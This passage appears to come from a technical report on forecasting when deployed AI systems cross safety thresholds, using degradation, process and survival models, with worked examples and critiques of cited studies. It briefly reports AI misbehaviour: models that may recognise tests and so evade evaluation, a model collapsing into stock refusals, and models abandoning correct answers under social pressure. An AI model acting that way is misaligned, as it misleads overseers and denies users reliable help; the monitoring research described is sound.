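The simplest way to estimate accuracy is to average the model's confidence. Suppose a classifier is calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. If it reports 95% confidence on 600 new cases and 70% on another 400, its expected accuracy is (600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.70) / 1,000, or 85%. Other methods detect changes in the distribution of inputs or outputs, on the assumption that unfamiliar data lead to more errors.

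Each of these methods depends on an assumption about what has changed. Guan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when doctors use a model trained on elderly patients for younger ones. In label shift, some answers become more or less common but cases with the same answer look as they did before, as in a disease outbreak. In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes, for example because of new clinical guidelines.

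A hypothetical filter shows why the kind of shift matters. The filter blocks every request that contains certain suspicious wording. Last year 10% of requests were harmful, and the wording appeared in 80% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The filter was therefore wrong about 11% of all requests, made up of the 9% that were harmless but blocked and the 2% that were harmful but let through. This month the wording appears in 31% of requests, up from 17% last year.

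If the change in requests is covariate shift, a request with a given wording is as likely to be harmful as it was last year, and the error rate is now 18%. If it is label shift, the share of requests that are harmful has risen to 30%, and the error rate is 13%. The requests and the filter's decisions are the same in both cases, so an operator without labels can't tell whether the error rate has breached a safety threshold of 15%.

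*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, unless something is known about the classifier itself, its accuracy on new data can be estimated only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one relationship between inputs and labels. So no single method can work for every kind of shift.

Methods for estimating performance without labels make different assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) describes one that assumes covariate shift and requires the user to indicate which features changed, and another that assumes the new label proportions are known. The paper's own method allows the labels and a few features to shift together. A few fresh labels can help test such assumptions, so label-free estimates work better as a supplement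 to audits than as a replacement.

*McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build a practical warning from this idea. It picks out the inputs on which a model relies most and tests statistically whether their distribution has changed since training. The researchers compared its alarms with actual changes in the error rates of models that predict failures of hard disks and computing jobs. When the error rate had changed, McUDI detected the change in 69% of the batches of disk data and 82% of the batches of job data. When the error rate had not changed, it correctly recognised this in only 44% of the disk batches and 1% of the job batches.

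McUDI's alarm was on so often for the disk model that it saved little work. Using McUDI to decide when to retrain still led to about 23 retrainings out of a possible 25, and reduced the number of labels by 6%. McUDI also gives only a yes or a no, whereas a forecast needs a measure of how far the model has declined.

### Signals from inside the model

A developer with access to a model's internal calculations can look for signs of trouble while it is still writing. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, combine three such signals into a Fatigue Index:

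Fatigue Index = 0.40 × attention loss + 0.35 × entropy deviation + 0.25 × drift.

Each part of the index runs from 0 to 1. Attention loss is high when the model gives little weight to the original prompt. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the index rises when entropy leaves a fixed "healthy" band. Drift is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt.

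They tested nine open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on answers of up to 120 tokens. In the main experiments, which used the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the index jumped within the first five tokens and then climbed more slowly. Its average path was similar across three sets of questions, so the index does reasonably well on monotonicity and similarity across tasks.

The index works less well as an early warning. Its correlation with the amount of repeated text was 0.82 to 0.86 over a full answer, but only 0.38 to 0.43 over the first 20 tokens. Part of the correlation is also built in, because repetitive text tends to have low entropy. The index averaged more than 0.81 on every set of questions, while the proposed alert switches on at 0.50, so an alert would do little to identify which answers had gone wrong.

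Marwah and colleagues validated the index only for detecting repetition, and they warn against treating it as a general safety indicator. An answer can have a high index value without being harmful or false, or a low one without being reliable. In one of their results, Llama-2-13B-Chat collapsed into stock refusals, which they count as a form of fatigue. A model in that state would still get an almost perfect safety score on a probe set of harmful requests.

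### Who sets the threshold

After choosing an indicator, someone still has to set its limit. UK financial regulators already require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption the firm considers tolerable. Firms usually express it as a length of time. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, points out that a time limit misses a typical AI failure, in which the service keeps running while its answers get worse. His example is a credit model that keeps scoring every application on time as the firm moves into a new group of customers, although its risk estimates no longer fit them.

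Shelby proposes that firms extend the tolerance to correctness and define in advance "how bad is too bad". They would then monitor the inputs, test the outputs against known cases and switch to a fallback when correctness drops below the limit. That limit would be the fixed threshold that a forecast needs. Shelby gives no numbers, so each firm would have to choose its own. Shelby also acknowledges that monitoring is much harder when an outside provider can change the model without notice.

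In medicine, a common approach is to set the limit relative to the model's own starting point. Guan and colleagues express it as

performance now < performance at validation − margin,

where validation is the testing done before deployment. With a margin of 0.05, a model that scored 0.90 fails below 0.85, and one that scored 0.86 fails below 0.81. The weaker model is therefore allowed to become worse than the stronger one ever could, even if both do the same job. A fixed minimum based on what patients need would avoid this.

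The choice of measure can matter more than the margin. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models remained good at ranking patients by risk, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates. A hospital that used the probabilities to decide on treatment but monitored only the ranking would have missed this growing problem.

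EU law requires makers of medical devices to monitor them after sale, and the EU AI Act creates a similar duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. Neither sets a general numerical limit on a model's error rate. Shelby reports that a provisional agreement in May 2026 postponed the AI Act's main high-risk obligations to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another.

Many of the thresholds that AI developers set in their safety frameworks concern dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Models cross such thresholds by becoming more capable, usually because the developer trains a new model or adds better tools. Predicting when this will happen requires forecasting progress in AI, and methods designed to predict wear are of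 little use for that.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to extensive non-public data when it examined Anthropic's assessment of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A forecast of a first-passage time can't be scored if informed people disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

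### When there is no agreed indicator

Some of the most serious risks have no accepted number to plot. In the same report, Anthropic assesses the risk that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend, in situations where this could do great harm. Its long argument combines tests, experience with earlier models and an assessment of safeguards. The result is a verbal rating, which Anthropic raised in August from "very low" to "low".

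Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR also reviewed this argument, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report, so it is better evidence of gaps in the argument than of the actual level of risk.

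Their doubt is about the most basic requirement of a health indicator, that it changes when the system's condition does. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance that the risk is high at 20%, and the assessment returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also returns "low" in 60% of cases where the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the evaluator's estimate only to 14%. If it returns "low" in only 10% of those cases, the estimate falls below 3%.

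Repeating an insensitive assessment every few months would give the same result each time, whether or not the risk was growing. Anthropic lists two limitations that could cause this. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. The one recorded change, from "very low" to "low", has no measurable size, so it can't be used to forecast when a threshold will be breached.

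## Extrapolating a trend to the threshold

If an operator has a metric, such as a chatbot's violation rate, and a limit for it, they can extend the trend to estimate when the metric will reach the limit. Two kinds of model do this. A path model assumes that each unit follows a smooth curve and that measurement errors scatter the readings around it. A process model assumes that the unit's condition itself moves partly at random. Similar-looking readings can produce a forecast of "three to nine months" with a path model and "two months to never" with a process model.

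### Path models

Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, write the general path model as

reading at time t = D(t) + error,

where D(t) is the true level of degradation. The unit fails at the first time when D(t) reaches the threshold D₀. Engineers choose the shape of D from what they know about the cause. Some kinds of wear follow a straight line, a crack grows faster as it gets longer, and other processes follow an S-shaped curve.

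One of their examples concerns 15 telecommunications lasers, which need more and more current to produce the same amount of light. A laser counts as failed when its current has risen by 10%. The rise is roughly linear, but each laser has its own slope. If the current rises by 2% every thousand hours, the laser fails at 5,000 hours, and if it rises by 2.5%, the laser fails at 4,000. The model treats the slopes as random draws from a single distribution. Once engineers have estimated that distribution from the tested lasers, they can calculate the lifetimes of lasers that nobody has tested:

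P(failed by time t) = P(D(t) ≥ D₀).

For a laser already in service, its own readings narrow down its slope, and the same calculation gives its remaining useful life.

This equation holds only if D never falls, which ensures that any laser that has crossed the threshold is still beyond it at time t. A chatbot's violation rate can cross its limit and then drop back below it, so forecasting the breach requires a model of when the rate first crosses the limit.

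### Drift and random movement

The Wiener process is the simplest such model. In its basic form,

level at time t = starting level + μt + σB(t).

The drift μ is the average change per week. B(t) is a random walk in continuous time with mean zero and standard deviation √t, and the volatility σ scales its movements. The typical size of the random part, σ√t, therefore grows more slowly than the accumulated drift, μt, which eventually becomes larger.

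If the level starts a distance d below the threshold and the drift is upward, the first-passage time follows a distribution called the inverse Gaussian, with

mean = d/μ and variance = dσ²/μ³.

The mean time to reach the threshold is the distance d divided by the speed μ. After d/μ weeks, the level has a standard deviation of σ√(d/μ) percentage points. Dividing by μ converts this to weeks, and squaring the result gives the variance, dσ²/μ³.

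Suppose a chatbot's violation rate is 1.0% and the limit is 2.0%. The rate drifts upward by 0.05 points a week, with a volatility of 0.1 points per square root of a week. The mean time to a breach is 1.0/0.05, or 20 weeks. The variance is 1.0 × 0.1²/0.05³, or 80, so the standard deviation is about 9 weeks. The distribution is skewed, with a median of about 18 weeks and the middle 90% between 9 and 37 weeks.

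The chance that the rate is above the limit in week 20 is 50%, but the chance that it has crossed the limit by then is about 59%. The second figure is higher because it includes cases where the rate crossed the limit earlier and then fell back below it. An operator who calculated only the chance of being above the limit on a given date would understate the risk of a breach.

Slow trends are much harder to forecast because the variance is inversely proportional to the cube of the drift. If the drift were 0.025 points a week, the mean would double to 40 weeks and the standard deviation would nearly triple to 25. Forecasts also remain imprecise close to the limit. At a rate of 1.8% and the original drift, the mean and standard deviation are both 4 weeks.

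Other process models allow only upward steps, which suits irreversible wear. A violation rate can fall, so the Wiener process fits it better, although it also allows negative rates, which are impossible. When a more complicated model has no formula for the crossing time, engineers simulate many possible futures instead, for example with particle filters.

### Estimating the drift from eight weeks of data

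So far the operator has known the drift, which no real operator does. Suppose the violation rate rose from 0.6% to 1.0% over the past eight weeks. The best estimate of the drift is the total change divided by the time, or 0.05 points a week. Its standard error is

σ/√t = 0.1/√8 = 0.035.

The 95% interval for the drift then runs from about −0.02 to 0.12 points a week. At 0.12 the rate would reach the limit in about eight weeks, but at −0.02 it is falling and would probably never reach it. The forecast is this wide even though the rate has risen by two-thirds in two months.

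Testing daily instead of weekly would not improve the drift estimate, which under this model depends only on the first and last levels, though the extra readings would help to estimate the volatility. Only a longer record reduces the standard error of the drift. Bringing it down to half the drift takes 16 weeks of data, and by then the rate would probably be at 1.4%. Bringing it down to a fifth would take 100 weeks, five times the expected time to a breach.

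These figures assume that the fluctuations are real, but the fluctuations might be measurement error. If an operator tests 10,000 new requests each week and the true rate is 1%, each reading has a standard error of 0.10 points, so sampling error alone would produce a good deal of scatter. Suppose the true rate follows a straight line and the operator has nine weekly readings, from week 0 to week 8, each with an independent error of 0.1 points. The standard error of the slope is then only 0.013 points a week. The slope's 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 0.075 points a week, so the forecast ranges from 13 to 40 weeks.

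The two forecasts differ because random movements add up from week to week and sampling errors do not. An operator can check which assumption fits better by calculating the sampling error and seeing how much of the scatter it leaves unexplained, but eight weeks of readings are seldom enough to tell.

Clark and colleagues recommend path models in most cases because these models can handle curved trends and changing conditions more easily. They also warn that a path model's confidence bands can be too narrow when the errors are large, and that a process model captures this uncertainty better if its average trend is right. This matters for a deployed AI model because its violation rate can rise and fall as users and their requests change, and a path model would treat these real changes as noise.

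### Updating the drift with earlier experience

An operator who has run similar models before doesn't have to rely on eight weeks of data alone. Bayesian updating combines a prior distribution, which describes what the operator believed about the drift beforehand, with the new measurements. If the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the level has changed by x in t weeks, then

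updated drift = (m/s² + x/σ²) / (1/s² + t/σ²).

The updated drift estimate is an average of the prior mean and the drift in the new data, weighted toward whichever is more precise.

Suppose the violation rates of the company's earlier chatbots drifted upward by an average of 0.03 points a week, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between chatbots. The new chatbot's rate has risen by 0.4 points in eight weeks, or 0.05 points a week. Weighting each drift by the inverse of its variance gives an updated drift of (2,500 × 0.03 + 800 × 0.05)/(2,500 + 800), or 0.035 points a week, with a standard deviation of 0.017. The new data have a weight of 24%, and the central forecast moves from 20 weeks to 29.

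If the rate then rises to 1.6% over the next eight weeks, the updated drift is 0.043 points per week. With 0.4 points left before the threshold, the central forecast is a breach in about 9 weeks, which is about 11 weeks earlier than previously forecast.

When the drift is uncertain, the average time to a breach stops being useful, because some of the possible drifts never lead to one. The operator can still calculate the chance of a breach by a given date. These are the chances in week 8, when the rate is at 1.0%:

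| What the operator knows about the drift | Breach within 8 weeks | Breach within 12 weeks | Breach within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.05 points a week | 2.5% | 17% | 99% |
| Only the eight weeks of data | 8% | 27% | 82% |
| Eight weeks of data and the earlier chatbots | 2% | 10% | 82% |

Uncertainty about the drift makes both an early breach and a very late one more likely. Including data from the earlier chatbots lowers the estimated chance of a breach within 12 weeks from 27% to 10%, so the forecast depends heavily on whether they are a good guide to the new one. Clark and colleagues could use very vague priors in their Bayesian example because they had repeated measurements on 48 coating specimens. A developer with four or five earlier deployments has to rely on the prior much more. Vela and colleagues showed that, among ordinary prediction models, a new model may not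 decline as its predecessor did.

### Forecasting when software would run out of memory

The closest precedent for forecasting an AI model's breach is research on software ageing in the 1990s. Long-running programs can accumulate errors until they slow down or crash, even though their code never changes. A common cause is a memory leak. *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server* (2016) explains that this happens when a program finishes a task without releasing all the memory it used.

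For *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging*, Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues (1998) monitored a network of UNIX workstations at Duke University for about 53 days. Every 15 minutes, they recorded the amount of free memory, the amount of used swap space (disk space that serves as extra memory), and the state of many other resources.

The readings rose and fell with the working day, which could hide a trend or be mistaken for one. The researchers used a test that compares pairs of readings from the same time on different days and counts the rises and falls. They estimated the slope as the median of the slopes between all such pairs, so that a few extreme readings would have little effect. They then extended a straight line to the point where the resource would run out, and called the time until that point the "estimated time to exhaustion".

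On one machine, Jefferson, free memory started at about 67,600 kilobytes and fell by 972 a day, so at that rate it would run out in 70 days. On another, Rossby, it started at about 40,800 and fell by 252 a day, so it would run out in 162 days. Other resources were not close to running out. Jefferson's table of running processes, for example, would have taken 6,696 days, or about 18 years, to fill.

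These forecasts couldn't be checked during the 53-day study because every forecast date fell after it ended. The published forecasts cover three machines, none of which failed during the study. Four other machines failed 12 times in total, and several of these failures probably resulted from exhausted memory or swap space.

Four of the failures occurred on a public workstation, Datc6, between six minutes and six hours after the file server Lincoln failed. The timing suggests that the server's failures caused them, in which case a trend in the workstation's own memory would not have predicted them. Garg and colleagues conceded that their estimates do not fully explain when machines failed, because the estimates leave out sudden spikes, daily cycles and interactions between resources.

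A follow-up study considered how hard the machine was working. Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova, in *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation*, describe over three months of data from Rossby, which the researchers sorted into eight levels and types of workload. In one of these states, swap use grew by 119 kilobytes every ten minutes, while in five others it grew by less than one. They estimated how often the machine was in each state and calculated an average rate of growth. The results differed greatly from those of a simple trend over time:

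| Resource on Rossby | Days to exhaustion, time trend only | Days to exhaustion, with workload |
|---|---|---|
| Swap space | 2,276 | 454 |
| Free memory | 61 | 50 |

The confidence intervals differed even more. For swap space, the slope's 95% interval corresponds to 2,274 to 2,279 days in the time-only model and 272 to 1,770 days in the model that includes workload. The time-only range is just five days wide, and it doesn't overlap with the other. For free memory, the workload model's interval for the slope includes zero, so the forecast runs from 17 days to never, much like the chatbot's forecast.

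Trivedi and colleagues considered the workload model better because machines had failed from exhaustion much sooner than the time-only model predicted. This is weak evidence, since any method that gave earlier dates would have come closer. But in their data, the rate of depletion did depend on use. Researchers have similarly found that the rate at which paint coatings weather depends on their exposure. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Modern Reliability Data*, describe a path model in which the damage added each day depends on that day's ultraviolet radiation, temperature and humidity.

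The usual remedy for software ageing is to restart the program from a clean state before it fails, which doesn't always require a forecast. Trivedi and colleagues mention a fatal failure of the Patriot missile-defence system that operators could have prevented by restarting its computer after every eight hours of running. An AI agent whose memory fills with similar entries has a comparable problem, and its operator could clear or rebuild the memory on a fixed schedule. Forecasts become useful when a reset has drawbacks, such as deleting things the user wants the agent to remember.

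Memory exhaustion should be one of the easier failures to forecast, because a computer can measure its free memory almost exactly, the threshold is zero, and the researchers had thousands of readings from each machine. A deployed model's violation rate is much harder to measure.

### Forecasting when to retrain a classifier

On AI models, the most careful test of this kind of forecasting concerns retraining. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Replacing an outdated classifier reduces its mistakes but costs money and staff time. Their method chooses when to retrain so as to keep the total cost low:

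total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates over all periods.

Here α is the cost of one retraining relative to the cost of errors.

The method, UPF (Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster), learns from about seven earlier models. A developer can test each old model on data from its own period and every later period, so seven models provide 28 error rates. A linear regression then predicts the error rate from the model's training period, its period of use, the gap between them, and statistics on how much the data have changed. It can therefore forecast error rates for the current model and for models that nobody has trained yet.

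Each forecast is a distribution of possible error rates. In every period, UPF adds up these forecasts to estimate the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. It picks the option with the lower 95th-percentile cost, so that the decision allows for a fairly bad outcome. It then refits the regression with the latest results.

Regol and colleagues compared UPF with three drift detectors, ADWIN, KSWIN and FHDDM, and with three versions of a method called CARA. Drift detectors test for a statistically significant change in the data or in the error rate, and the researchers retrained the classifier whenever one raised an alarm. Unlike the detectors, CARA takes the cost of retraining into account, but it relies on stronger assumptions about how the data change. The researchers also calculated the cost of the best possible retraining schedule, which requires knowing all future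 error rates.

They averaged the costs over a range of values of α, from free retraining to retraining so expensive that it is never worthwhile. In the table, the possible saving is the difference between the best alternative method and perfect foresight:

| Dataset and task | Best alternative | Cost of UPF compared with it | Share of the possible saving achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: will the price rise or fall? | CARA | −5.0% | 47% |
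| Airplanes: will the flight be late? | CARA | +0.5% | None |
| YelpCHI: is the review genuine? | CARA | −0.1% | 5% |
| Epicgames: will the site pick this review as a top critique? | CARA | −0.4% | 41% |
| iWildCam: which animal is in the photo? | ADWIN | −18.4% | 55% |
| Gauss (synthetic) | CARA | −0.3% | 10% |
| Circles (synthetic) | CARA | −8.0% | 59% |

UPF was the best method on six of the seven datasets, although the paper's abstract says it consistently outperformed the alternatives on all seven. It saved 5% or more on three of those six and less than 0.5% on the other three. The largest gain, on the animal photos, comes from three trials, compared with ten for the other datasets.

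On the electricity data, when the retraining cost was low, UPF retrained the classifier 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy. The best possible schedule would have retrained it 5.6 times and reached 83%. Because UPF planned for bad outcomes, it skipped many retrainings that would have been worth their cost. When the retraining cost was high, UPF almost never retrained and came within 1% of the lowest possible cost.

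These results show that a handful of earlier models can reveal a pattern in how later ones age, at least for ordinary classifiers. They don't show that UPF could forecast a breach, because Regol and colleagues set no limit on the error rate and judged the method by its total cost. Several good months can offset a bad one in that total, but the bad month could still breach a safety threshold.

UPF also treats the uncertainty in each period's error rate as independent of the others. Suppose that, for each of the next eight periods, it gives a 10% chance that the error rate will exceed a limit. If the periods are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the same unknown factor affects all of them equally, the chance is only 10%. An operator who wanted a first-passage time would have to model how the errors in different periods are related.

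### Forecasting an agent's health score

One recent system comes much closer to a full remaining-useful-life forecast for AI agents. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes software from Shanghai Qijing Digital Technology that combines 20 signals into a health score called the Trust Margin. The signals include how full the agent's context is, how often it repeats the same tool call, and how many of its outputs pass automatic checks. One signal concerns unsafe tool calls, but most measure whether the system is running smoothly.

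The score runs from 0 to 100. The system issues an alert when the score is below 70 and begins a controlled shutdown when it is below 50. Once the score is below 70, the software extrapolates the recent rate of change to estimate when the score will reach 50. For example, if the score is 60 and falling by 2 points an hour, a straight-line extrapolation has it reaching 50 in five hours.

Liu collected data from six agents over 15 days. The score never fell below 53.8, so the data contain no breach to check a forecast date against. The evaluation instead measures how well the software predicted the score, mostly eight hours ahead.

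In Liu's main result, 99.65% of forecasts were within 10 points of the actual score. This is a weak test because the score rarely moved that far in eight hours. Scores ranged from 53.8 to 93.0, but 83% of the readings were between 80 and 90. In the 13,250 cases that Liu sorts by size of change, the score changed by 5 points or more in only 88, and by 10 or more in only two. A rule that always predicted no change would therefore have been within 10 points in 99.98% of these cases.

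A no-change rule might have had a higher or lower average error than exponential smoothing, Liu's best eight-hour method. Exponential smoothing was wrong by 1.2 points on average, while the sorted cases imply that the no-change rule's average error must be between 0.7 and 2.0 points.

Liu also reports that exponential smoothing predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, and compares this with 50% for random guessing. But the method predicted a fall in every case, and the score fell in 76.8% of them, so it did no better than always predicting a fall would have.

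The method never predicts a rise, so its 93% accuracy on changes of 3 to 5 points means only that 93% of those changes were falls, though the report presents it as evidence that the method works better when an agent is really getting worse. The predictions can warn an operator only if the size of the predicted fall is informative. An alert set at a predicted fall of 5 points would have caught only 8.5% of the cases that Liu counts as degradation.

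The signals may have had little trend. The software fitted 1,008 forecasting models to individual signals, and in 74% of them the setting that controls how strongly new readings affect the forecast ended up at zero, so those models predicted the historical average. Forecasts further ahead were also much less accurate. The average error of exponential smoothing rose from 0.5 points at two hours to 1.2 at eight hours and 2.9 at 24 hours.

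The report's count of degradation events is two, four or nine, depending on the passage and the definition. The two severe events both began at 08:31 on 19 June, when an outside service the agents relied on suddenly became unavailable, so they are better treated as one. The score of one command-line agent dropped immediately from about 79 to 62, fell to 54 within 20 minutes, and was back at 79 by 10:10. Extrapolating the earlier scores could not have predicted this step change.

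In separate tests, Liu deliberately caused five kinds of fault, such as exhausted memory or a loop of tool calls, and reports predicting the resulting fall in the score to within 0.3 points. These predictions did not cover when a fault would occur.

One case in the report suggests where a forecast might have worked. Several agents' scores fell together, and engineers traced the cause to a memory leak in a server that all the agents used. The operations team took 47 minutes to find and diagnose the problem. The Trust Margin revealed it after about 16 minutes, but by then the agents had already started to fail. The server's memory had presumably been filling up for some time before the failures, and an operator could have extrapolated the memory use to a known limit, as Garg and colleagues did in 1998.

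## Estimating the chance of failure when no trend is visible

When an outage cuts an agent's health score within minutes, there is no trend to extrapolate. An operator can still use a survival model, which needs only failure times, to estimate how often such failures happen and whether they become more or less likely as the system ages.

### The hazard and the survival curve

Let time run in steps, such as days or conversation turns, and let T be the step at which a system first fails. The discrete hazard is

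h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

the chance of failing at step t for a system that has got that far. A system survives t steps only by getting through each of them, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)) = Π(1 − h(u)).

To estimate the hazard at a step, an analyst divides the number of failures at that step by the number of systems still at risk. Subtracting each hazard from one and multiplying the results for all steps up to t gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of S(t). A right-censored record counts as at risk until it ends.

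*TAF-MED* (2026) reports how often chatbots gave unsafe guidance in three-turn conversations about self-treatment. The first reply was safe in 2,915 conversations. The second was unsafe in 1,565 of these, a hazard of 53.7%. The third was unsafe in 224 of the remaining 1,350, a hazard of 16.6%. The chance of surviving both turns was therefore 0.463 × 0.834, or 39%. Conversations that later recovered still count as failed.

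The hazard fell by more than two-thirds in one turn, but individual conversations may not have become safer. Suppose half of all conversations have a constant hazard of 40% a turn and the other half a constant hazard of 2%. The overall hazard still falls, from 21% on the first turn to 16% on the second and 12% on the third, because more of the high-hazard conversations fail early and leave the pool. Statisticians call this hidden variation between units frailty, and it complicates nearly every hazard estimate for AI systems.

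### Why a constant hazard defeats prognosis

Suppose a deployed model has a 1% chance of failing each day, whatever its age, and let E be its expected remaining life in days. The current day counts as one day, and with probability 0.99 the model is still working at the end of it and its expected remaining life is again E. So E = 1 + 0.99E, which gives E = 100. This equation doesn't depend on the model's age, so a model that has run for 300 days has the same expected remaining life as a new one.

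A forecast of the failure date is then nearly useless, because the middle 90% of possible dates runs from about 5 days ahead to about 300, and waiting doesn't narrow that range. Replacing the model with an identical fresh copy doesn't make failure less likely either. But the operator knows that the chance of a failure in the next 30 days is 26%, which is enough to decide whether to keep a fallback ready.

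The Weibull distribution allows the hazard to change with age:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k) and h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1).

The scale λ sets how long lifetimes are, and the shape k sets whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises. With λ at 100 days, the chances of failing in the next 30 days are:

| Shape k | Hazard | New system | System that has survived 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls with age | 42% | 13% |
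| 1 | Constant | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | Rises with age | 9% | 50% |

Retiring old systems on a schedule makes sense only when k is above 1. When k is below 1, it is better to monitor the new systems and keep the ones that have survived.

### Adding what the operator knows about each case

A hazard usually depends on more than age. A proportional-hazards model multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age:

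h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx).

Here x is a condition, such as a hostile user, and h₀ is the hazard when x is zero. If exp(β) is 2, a hostile user doubles the hazard on turn 1 and on turn 20. The usual version, the Cox model, estimates h₀ from the data instead of assuming a formula for it.

An accelerated-failure-time (AFT) model stretches or shrinks time instead:

log T = μ + θx + σε,

where ε is random variation. If exp(θ) is 0.5, everything happens in half the time, and a median lifetime of six turns becomes three. For a Weibull distribution the two descriptions coincide, because halving every lifetime multiplies the hazard by 2^k at every age. For most other distributions they differ.

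### How long a model keeps to a correct answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied these models to conversations. They tested nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 700 questions in 39 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, a script challenged it up to eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that an expert disagreed. They counted a conversation as failed as soon as the model gave up its correct answer, and as right-censored if the model kept it for all eight turns. The data cover 36,951 turns.

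The survival models used the question's subject and difficulty, the prompt's length, which language model was used, and several measures of drift. A separate program converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Abrupt drift is the distance between the lists for one prompt and the next, and accumulated drift is the sum of those distances so far.

On conversations kept back for testing, the results were:

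| Survival model | Concordance (higher is better) | Integrated Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull AFT | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Weibull AFT, with drift effects specific to each language model | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Cox, basic | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox, with drift effects specific to each language model | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Random survival forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.845 | 0.190 |

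Concordance is the share of conversation pairs whose order of failure the model predicts correctly, so random guessing would score 0.5. All the models ranked conversations about equally well. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast chance of survival and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure), here also averaged over the eight turns. The Weibull model's Brier score was about half that of the Cox models.

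Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the proportional-hazards assumption, since their checks showed that the effect of abrupt drift changed over the conversation. But a Weibull AFT model also has proportional hazards, so this can't be the whole explanation. From the third turn on, the Cox models scored worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% survival would get, which suggests a more basic problem with their probabilities. The AFT models' late scores are oddly good. The log-normal version scored 0.000 on turn 8, which would require a confident, correct forecast for every conversation scored. On the first turn, the Weibull and basic Cox models scored the same. The rankings therefore look more dependable than the size of the Weibull model's advantage.

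Abrupt drift was associated with much higher risk, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Accumulated drift was associated with lower risk, and with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long in the AFT model. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually.

A simpler possibility is that longer-lived conversations accumulate more drift merely because they have more turns. This would happen if the conversation summaries used in the AFT models stop at the failure. The paper also reports a contrary result, a median survival of 4.2 turns for the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. These are reasons not to treat accumulated drift as a sign of safety yet.

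Li and colleagues also turned the Weibull model into an early-warning system. After each turn, it computes the chance of failure within the next two turns,

risk = 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t),

and raises an alert when this exceeds a level chosen on the training data. Of 140 test conversations, 88 failed. The system gave advance warning in 76% of these, with a median lead of two turns, and raised a false alert in 19% of the 52 that survived. A simple alarm based on drift alone warned in 62% of the failing conversations and raised false alerts in 32% of the others.

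Two turns would be enough to switch to a more cautious model or bring in a person, although the researchers ran the system only on finished conversations. The false-alert rate would be a bigger obstacle in ordinary use, because failures would probably be rarer than in the test, where 63% of conversations failed. If only 1% of 10,000 conversations failed, the same rates would produce 76 correct warnings and about 1,900 false ones. The test also counted abandoning a correct exam answer as a failure, which is not a safety violation, and the drift measures might predict harmful replies less well.

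### Three hazard shapes in one experiment

Most of the language models in that study share one survival curve with adjustments, but the curve's shape may differ from model to model. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) tested this in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* with a version of the marshmallow experiment, in which children can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or take the smaller reward, which ended the run. They collected 84,540 runs from eight models.

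About one agent in six gave in. The hazard was 6.2% on the first step and averaged about 0.7% a step over the other 19. The researchers identified three shapes behind this average:

- **Near-flat.** GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low hazard throughout.
- **Early spike.** Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps.
- **Two peaks.** Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small failed early or after about step 14, with fewer failures in between.

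A Weibull hazard can't have two peaks, since it only rises, only falls or stays level. Bogdanov and colleagues used a more flexible model,

log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α(t) + βx,

which estimates a separate α for every step. Such a model needs plenty of failures at every step, which a simulation can supply and a record of real incidents usually can't.

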